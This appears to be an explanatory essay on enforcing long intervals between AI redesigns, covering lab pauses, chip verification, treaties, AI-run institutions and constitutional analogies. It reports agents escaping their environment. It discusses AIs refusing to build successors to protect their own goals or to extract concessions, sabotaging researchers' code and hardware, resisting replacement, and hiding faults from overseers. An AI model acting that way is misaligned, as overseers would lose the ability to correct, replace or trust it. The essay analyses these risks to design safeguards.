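In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Constantin reports had 1,134 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't propose a particular pace, but the tools would make a limit enforceable if governments later chose one.

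The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. These measures could lower p by helping people examine each successor better, but wouldn't directly affect how many successors there are.

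| Proposal | What it would restrict | Likely effect on generations |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to build the next | The same number, a few months later |
| Limits on capability | Ability relative to people | Smaller steps, but any number of them |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Makes later limits easier to enforce |
| Manchester Compact | Development without oversight or checks | None directly |

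#### Whose interests would a limit serve?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can pay for mandatory assessments more easily than a small one, and a company with a lead benefits from rules that slow everyone down. But Anthropic has also asked for rules it expects to affect itself more than most of its competitors. It proposed regulating large developers' models at a tenth of the training computation it had earlier suggested as a starting point, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would cover more of its own models.

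Other critics doubt that Anthropic would keep to a limit. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The organisers pointed to its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Whatever the reasons, that decision shows that a company can withdraw a promise that only it has made when keeping it becomes expensive. A promise to redesign only every few decades would have to last through many chief executives, each facing the temptation shown in the payoff table.

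### How long can one company pause?

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* had reported in August that the company was suspending some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

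OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and used it to argue for shared rules that would stop cautious developers from falling behind.

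The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and seem to have had little effect on the pace of releases. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, only slightly longer than OpenAI's average gap between releases. The pauses may, however, have delayed models that OpenAI hasn't released yet. They show that a leading company can stop for two weeks to deal with a specific problem, but they are poor evidence that it could wait for years without such a problem.

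Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for a new model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, without an incident to prompt it. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This is a small example of how a longer interval can make a redesign safer. But the company's other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

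The same article describes pressure from investors as well as competitors, and suggests this pressure partly explains why Anthropic is waiting 14 days when its chief executive recommends 60 to 90. Both companies have asked governments or the rest of the industry to adopt common rules. They may be willing to accept restraint if others do too, or they may want to look responsible while continuing to race. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace its own technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree.

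### What could inspectors count?

Large training runs need many specialised chips, which fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check how their owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. The methods overlap, so one might detect a violation that another missed. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested against people trying to defeat it.

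An agreement could set a threshold for training computation, measured in basic arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy only 1,000 chips for the same time, so to detect runs of that size, inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, including smaller ones.

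Even the lower figure may matter, because developers no longer need the largest runs to make progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家. On the discussion site LessWrong, the anonymous commenter backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries that such efficient training undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups could soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Another reader replies that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

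Laws have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators in America, Europe and China largely assumed that AI advances through larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. An inspector who counted only pretraining runs would miss these improvements.

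Public deployments are easy to notice, although the model behind a name can change, as with OpenAI's "chat-latest". Use inside a laboratory is much harder for outsiders to see, and it matters more here because that is where an AI helps to design its successor. Fine-tuning may take so little computation that it looks like ordinary use of the chips. A new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a few files, and an inspector who learned it would hold a valuable trade secret.

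Evaluators who work inside a company could see some of this. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier developer, with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. These assessments would form a register of new models, which inspectors could use to count the generations. The count would be reliable only if evaluators could spot models that a company had failed to register.

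### What would count as a redesign?

A rule would also have to define a redesign precisely, since developers would have a strong reason to describe new systems as updates. Suppose an agreement counted only new pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, and Lorica attributes much of the 22-point difference in their ability scores to reinforcement learning. If a developer made such a gain by training an existing model further, the agreement would not count it as a redesign.

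This loophole could make AI less safe. The rule would push developers towards repeated retraining, where experiments by Roe and colleagues suggest that drift builds up more than it does over fresh starts. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss to push developers towards riskier methods in a similar way.

If an agreement counted every change as a redesign, a developer that fixed a security flaw would use up one of its allowed redesigns, so it might leave the flaw in place for years. A workable definition could count a system as redesigned if its weights came from a new training run, or if its updates together exceeded a limit on total change like the one suggested earlier for maintenance. Inspectors would need to keep some of their tests secret, because a developer that knew them all could train a very different system to give the old system's answers.

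Amodei's waiting period raises the same difficulty, because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release ten small improvements, none of them significant by itself, and use each one immediately to build the next. In his estimate, Lifland assumes that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, and he calls this assumption generous.

An agreement meant to last decades would also have to account for training becoming more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to build a system of a given ability halved every year. A training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁰ after twenty years, and a single chip of the kind described above could do it in three days. Inspectors would be unable to rely on counting chips long before a 45-year interval ended.

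## Who could enforce a limit for centuries?

A 45-year interval is longer than most careers, so few of the people who agreed on a limit would still be in office for the first redesign under it. Over 500 years, the limit would have to hold for about eleven redesigns. Even a short lapse would add a lot of risk. In the main example, keeping to the interval leaves a 20% risk of losing control over 500 years. If developers ignored the limit for just 20 years and redesigned the AI annually, with a 1% risk each time, those 20 years alone would carry an 18% risk.

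### Four possible enforcers

| Enforcer | Power to stop a redesign | Reason to keep the limit | What could end it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant authority | Very high | No rivals to outpace | A change of mind at the top | Nobody can correct it |
| A treaty among states | High while the major powers belong | Fear of each other's redesigns | One major power leaving | A sudden race |
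| A human body that controls computing | High while training needs many chips | Its legal mandate | Corruption, or more efficient training | Power over everyone who needs chips |
| The AI itself | High if only it can design a successor | Whatever its training instilled | Retraining, drift or replacement | It stops obeying people |

A dominant authority, such as a world government with no military rival, could delay redesigning its AI without falling behind a competitor. But its leaders might still want a newer AI, perhaps to make their citizens richer or to defeat opponents at home, and nobody outside could make them obey the limit.

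A state that signs a treaty can still leave it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a treaty on redesigns fails when any of five major powers leaves, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaving per year, the treaty has an even chance of lasting about 28 years. An even chance of lasting 500 years would require each power's yearly chance of leaving to be below 0.03%.

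A human institution that controlled the world's large data centres could refuse to supply chips for a training run, whoever had ordered it. This would work even if the AI were willing to design a successor. But as training becomes more efficient, the institution would have to control ever smaller groups of chips. The institution could also demand favours from any company or government that needed computing power. Giving one body control of the chips and another the right to approve redesigns would reduce this danger, because neither could carry out a redesign alone.

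The AI could watch constantly for secret training runs, and if people could no longer design a successor without it, its refusal to help might be enough to enforce the limit. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest combining the AI with a treaty. States that disagree could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to stop any state from backing out. But such systems would have to be able to defeat the states that built them, so a flaw in their design would be as hard to remove as the treaty.

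### Could an AI-run institution last for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the much broader claim that institutions run by AI could faithfully pursue almost any fixed aim for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible but don't say how likely it is. Their three-step argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

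The first step is to preserve a record of what the founders wanted. A written rule leaves later readers to guess how the founders would have judged cases they never considered. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that had discussed many cases with the founders, and consult it when a new one arose. For a limit on redesigns, the founders might discuss thousands of borderline updates with an AI, then store it as a judge of what counts as a redesign.

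Digital storage can protect such a mind from random damage. Suppose each copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among nine is wrong about once in 80 million times. The institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any that were destroyed, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase them all.

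The second step, carrying out the aim, requires AI that shares it. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than aligning AI in general, because human-level AI would be enough and its values would only have to be close to the founders'. The AI could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban competitors.

Even a perfectly stored AI can drift, because it has to learn about a changing world and what it learns may alter its goals. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, tell them only what they need to know, and take a majority vote. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. If some argument reliably made copies disagree with their earlier selves, the institution could keep that argument from them. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

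The third step is to prevent disruption from outside. Past regimes have fallen to foreign invasion, the deaths of their leaders, new technology and revolts by their own supporters. An institution with no military rival and a workforce of loyal AIs would be much less exposed to all of these. It could assign an AI to watch every person, if it had to. In 2022, renting chips that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, and the price was likely to fall.

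Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. The third step also requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, which is a demanding condition.

The argument gives little reason to think the first AI will be safe. If nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule instead. Majority votes and spare copies also don't correct a flaw that every copy shares. And resetting each AI wouldn't stop the institution from accumulating records, procedures and exceptions. If Hanson is right that complex systems decay as they adapt, the institution could become fragile even though its members never aged.

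### Does such an institution still need redesigns?

Finnveden and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that avoid the problem of redesign in different ways. One never improves its AI, so it hands over control only once, and the AI never has to make an imperfect handover to a successor. If the institution also stops technological progress, the world changes little and the AI hardly becomes outdated. This removes the need for redesign, but the sacrifice would be enormous, because people would have to give up future medicine, science and wealth.

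The other kind of institution keeps improving its AI. Existing systems would test candidates only slightly more capable than themselves, with several testers and more computing time for each decision. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that this technique might work. It is the same as the method of small steps, so it assumes that redesign can be made very safe. With a redesign every 45 years, a million years would include about 22,000 redesigns. For a 50% chance of surviving them all, the risk from each redesign would have to be about 0.003%, ignoring the risk in the years between redesigns.

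An authority could also slow technological and social change without stopping it. Suppose it halved the pace, and the hazard of an ageing AI then rose half as fast. In the main example, the best interval between redesigns would lengthen from 45 to 63 years, and the chance of keeping control for 500 years would rise from 80% to 85%.

### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI might have its own reasons to enforce a limit. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a more capable AI with different goals threatens the AI that built it, just as it threatens people. An AI that can't align a successor to its own goals therefore has good reason not to build one.

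Salib argues that an AI could not simply copy its goals into a successor, because the goals an AI learns can differ from those its makers rewarded. One game-playing AI, for example, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Suppose engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips but does less of what the first AI cares about. To pass on its real goals, the first AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which is no easier for it than for human researchers.

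Whether an AI refuses depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and aligning the result. Salib expects them to arrive in that order. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would then refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a while if the decision were up to AIs. If alignment proved easier than expected, AIs would have less reason to wait, but people would probably have solved it too.

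Events since then give this prediction little support. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, even though nobody has solved alignment. In experiments, ordinary models usually left the human operator in control of a successor. This may change if future systems have stronger goals of their own.

There are several objections to relying on refusal:

- **Indifferent AIs may go ahead.** If 99 AIs refuse to build a successor because it wouldn't share their goals, the hundredth may build it because it doesn't care or wrongly believes that it has solved the problem. Even if each of 100 AIs had only a 1% chance of going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people, since there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code.
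- **Small steps may seem safe.** *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AIs could start by building a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. An AI that reasoned this way might approve a long series of small redesigns, which a limit is supposed to prevent.
- **People may insist.** Salib acknowledges that humans could push AI further without the AIs' help. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that developers can try again until a system complies, or punish refusals in training.

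The same discussion includes two stories from tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the result. In the other, the American AI refused to do further work on AI capabilities until the developers put people it trusted in power. The players were human, so these games are weak evidence about how real AIs would behave. But the second illustrates the serious danger that an AI able to block its own replacement could ask for something in return.

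The kind of refusal Salib describes also protects the AI's goals, whatever they are. An AI whose goals had drifted would refuse a successor built to correct it for the same reason it refused a dangerous one. Once it learned to align successors with its own goals, it would have no further reason to keep to the limit.

### Can an obedient AI enforce anything?

The AI in this scenario is meant to be corrigible. If the people in charge order an early redesign and it refuses, it is no longer corrigible. If it complies, the limit lasts only as long as those people want it.

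The founders could train the AI to refuse early redesigns even if later leaders asked for them. After the founders died, the AI would still be obeying them over living leaders. The training could also teach the AI to resist replacement at any time, not just before year 45, and its overseers might not find out until that year.

A less drastic approach is to define whose orders count. Suppose the law allows an early redesign only if two-thirds of a world assembly approve it, but the assembly's president orders one without a vote. The AI could ask for the vote first and still be obeying the people in charge. But if two-thirds of the assembly voted to abolish the limit, the AI would have to accept the result. If it refused because it believed someone had misled the members, it would be deciding for itself who speaks for humanity.

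This approach protects the limit from one impatient leader, but not from a determined majority. It also wouldn't stop a leader who could have the AI retrained to skip the vote, so people would have to guard the means of retraining separately.

It also matters whether the AI declines to help with a redesign or stops others from attempting one. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to more capable systems might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware. An AI that did this to its own overseers would already be out of control, even if the redesign it prevented was a bad idea. An obedient AI can safely look for secret training runs, explain the risks of an early redesign and report what it finds to several institutions at once, but people would have to enforce the limit.

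### How long do human rules last?

National constitutions are a useful test of whether people can enforce a limit for centuries, since they also restrict powerful leaders and are meant to outlast their authors. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers constitutions in every independent state since 1789. Their average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Even in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average was 32 years, less than one interval in the main example.

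Constitutions seem to become less likely to be replaced as they age, whereas the AI's hazard is expected to rise. Elkins reports in the blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* that the yearly risk of replacement peaks at about 2.7% around age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. If it then stayed at 2%, a constitution that had reached 50 would have about a one in 9,000 chance of reaching 500. The risk may keep falling after 50, but too few constitutions have lasted long enough to measure it well. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years, though many of the others had been adopted too recently to do so.

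Constitutions that were easy to amend lasted much longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each one was from its amendment rules, such as the size of the majority required. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. They controlled for wars, coups, ethnic divisions and other influences, but flexible constitutions may have had advantages that the researchers didn't measure. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* also points out that the written procedure is an imperfect guide to how easy a constitution is to amend.

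Their explanation is that leaders who can't change a constitution legally will get rid of it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and introduced another. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also faced term limits in the 1990s and 2000s, but they obtained amendments, and the constitutions survived.

However, the term limits in those three countries did not survive unchanged, so the survival figures probably overstate how long a particular limit would last. A flexible constitution could last 500 years while its citizens changed the replacement interval from 45 years to one year. Mexico is more encouraging. Its 1917 constitution restricted presidents to one term, and no president had successfully broken that limit when Elkins and colleagues wrote.

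They attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. A constitution has no outside police force, so it works only if many people are ready to resist a leader who breaks it. Each of them is safer staying quiet unless the others act too. A clear written rule helps them act together because everyone can see when a leader has broken it. "At least 45 years between redesigns" would serve this purpose better than "no unnecessary redesigns". Constitutions approved by a public vote or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. Longer, more specific texts also survived slightly longer, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

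### Should later generations be able to change the limit?

The case for a fixed limit is that a redesign endangers everyone who lives after it, while many of its benefits go to the people who order it. They get a more capable AI at once, but most of those who would suffer from a permanent loss of control are not yet born and can't vote. A fixed limit therefore restricts later generations but also protects each of them from redesigns ordered by the generations before it.

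Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against binding later generations. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, quoted by History News Network, he wrote that a constitution naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force. He estimated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, so a longer term would let the dead rule the living. With today's life expectancy, the figure would be higher. Governing's *America's Constitution in 2021* quotes Jefferson's comparison of an old constitution to a boy's coat that a grown man still has to wear. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements from the dead, and that a government revised so often might lose the public's respect.

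For an AI, the possibility of error is an even better reason to allow revision. The founders would have to choose an interval before anyone could measure the risk of a redesign or how fast the hazard rises with age. People two centuries later will know more about both. If the founders chose one year because they wrongly thought redesigns were very safe, nobody should have to keep to that interval.

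Both sides can have part of what they want, because in the main example any interval from 20 to 100 years lowers the chance of keeping control by at most about six percentage points. A constitution could let each generation choose within that range by a simple majority and require a much larger majority to go outside it. The range depends on invented numbers, so it would also have to be open to revision.

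#### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule, which requires a share of the votes such as two-thirds or three-quarters, protects a limit from a narrow or temporary majority. But if experience showed that the interval between redesigns was too long, the same rule would let a minority keep a dangerously old AI in service. The rule also gives little protection if nearly everyone relies on the same AI for advice, because that AI could spend decades persuading the public to allow a successor.

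#### Waiting periods

According to The Local, Norwegian legislators who want to change the constitution must propose the change shortly after one general election and wait until after the next to vote on it. Voters can therefore replace them before the vote. A similar rule would stop people from abandoning the limit in a panic, while letting them change it if they still wanted to a few years later.

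Banning all changes for a fixed time is riskier. Elkins and colleagues mention a Bolivian constitution of 1828 that forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivia had a new one by 1831.

#### Expiry dates

A limit that expires every 19 years would need 26 renewals in 500 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 26 succeeded would be about 6%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 77%. People could restore a limit that had lapsed, but they might lose control of the AI first.

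If the old limit ends when nobody can agree, those who want faster redesigns only have to block its renewal. If it stays in force until a vote changes it, people still get a regular chance to reconsider it, and a deadlock does less harm.

Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution can also become more permanent gradually. The first agreement might last 20 years, and later ones could last longer as people gained experience. This approach suits a limit on redesigns because nobody yet knows what the best limit is. However, the early agreements would be the easiest to abandon, and competition might be fiercest while they were in force.

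### Who may order an early redesign?

An old AI may start to fail before its replacement is due. For instance, it might begin to hide mistakes from its overseers, or attackers might find a method that works on every copy. A rule with no exceptions would then force people to either keep a dangerous system or break the law, and breaking it once might make them more willing to break it again.

Few failures would justify a hurried redesign. Suppose the normal procedure takes four years and carries a 1% risk, while an emergency redesign happens at once but carries a 5% risk because overseers have less time to check the successor. Hurrying adds four percentage points of risk and avoids four years with the old system. It is safer only if the old system's hazard is above 1% a year, a level that ordinary ageing in the main example would take a thousand years to reach. The exception should therefore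 cover specific, serious faults, not an AI that is merely out of date.

Leaders have often used real crises to escape limits. Elkins and colleagues cite Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court during the American Civil War, and Indira Gandhi, who suspended elections in India during emergency rule in the 1970s. A government that wanted a more capable AI could describe the current AI's age as an emergency. If governments used this argument to replace the AI every ten years, the chance of keeping control for 500 years would fall from 80% to 59%.

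One protection is to give the decision to redesign to a panel whose members gain nothing from a newer AI. Suppose the panel has nine members, and each independently has a 20% chance of supporting an unnecessary redesign and an 80% chance of supporting a necessary one.

| Votes needed | Unnecessary redesigns approved | Necessary redesigns approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 98% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 74% |

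If a government made an unnecessary request every year, a simple majority would approve about ten in 500 years, nearly doubling the number of redesigns. If approval required seven votes, the panel would probably approve none, but it would also reject about a quarter of necessary requests. These figures hold only if the members judge independently. If they all relied on the same report, one false report could mislead all nine members, so they would need separate advisers and direct access to the evidence.

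The panel could safely be strict if overseers had other ways to make the AI safer while they waited. The overseers who found the fault could have the power to restrict what the AI may do, remove its notes or restore an earlier copy without asking the panel. These measures are easier to reverse than a redesign, and leaders who want a more capable AI gain nothing from them. Overseers could also keep a reserve successor that they had already examined at length, which would make an emergency redesign less hasty. Someone would have to guard this successor and retest it as it aged.

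Overseers should not rely mainly on the AI's reports about its own condition, since it could fake a decline or hide a real fault. They would need tests they could run and interpret without its help. They would also have to act early, because permission to replace the AI is useless once it prevents anyone from replacing it.
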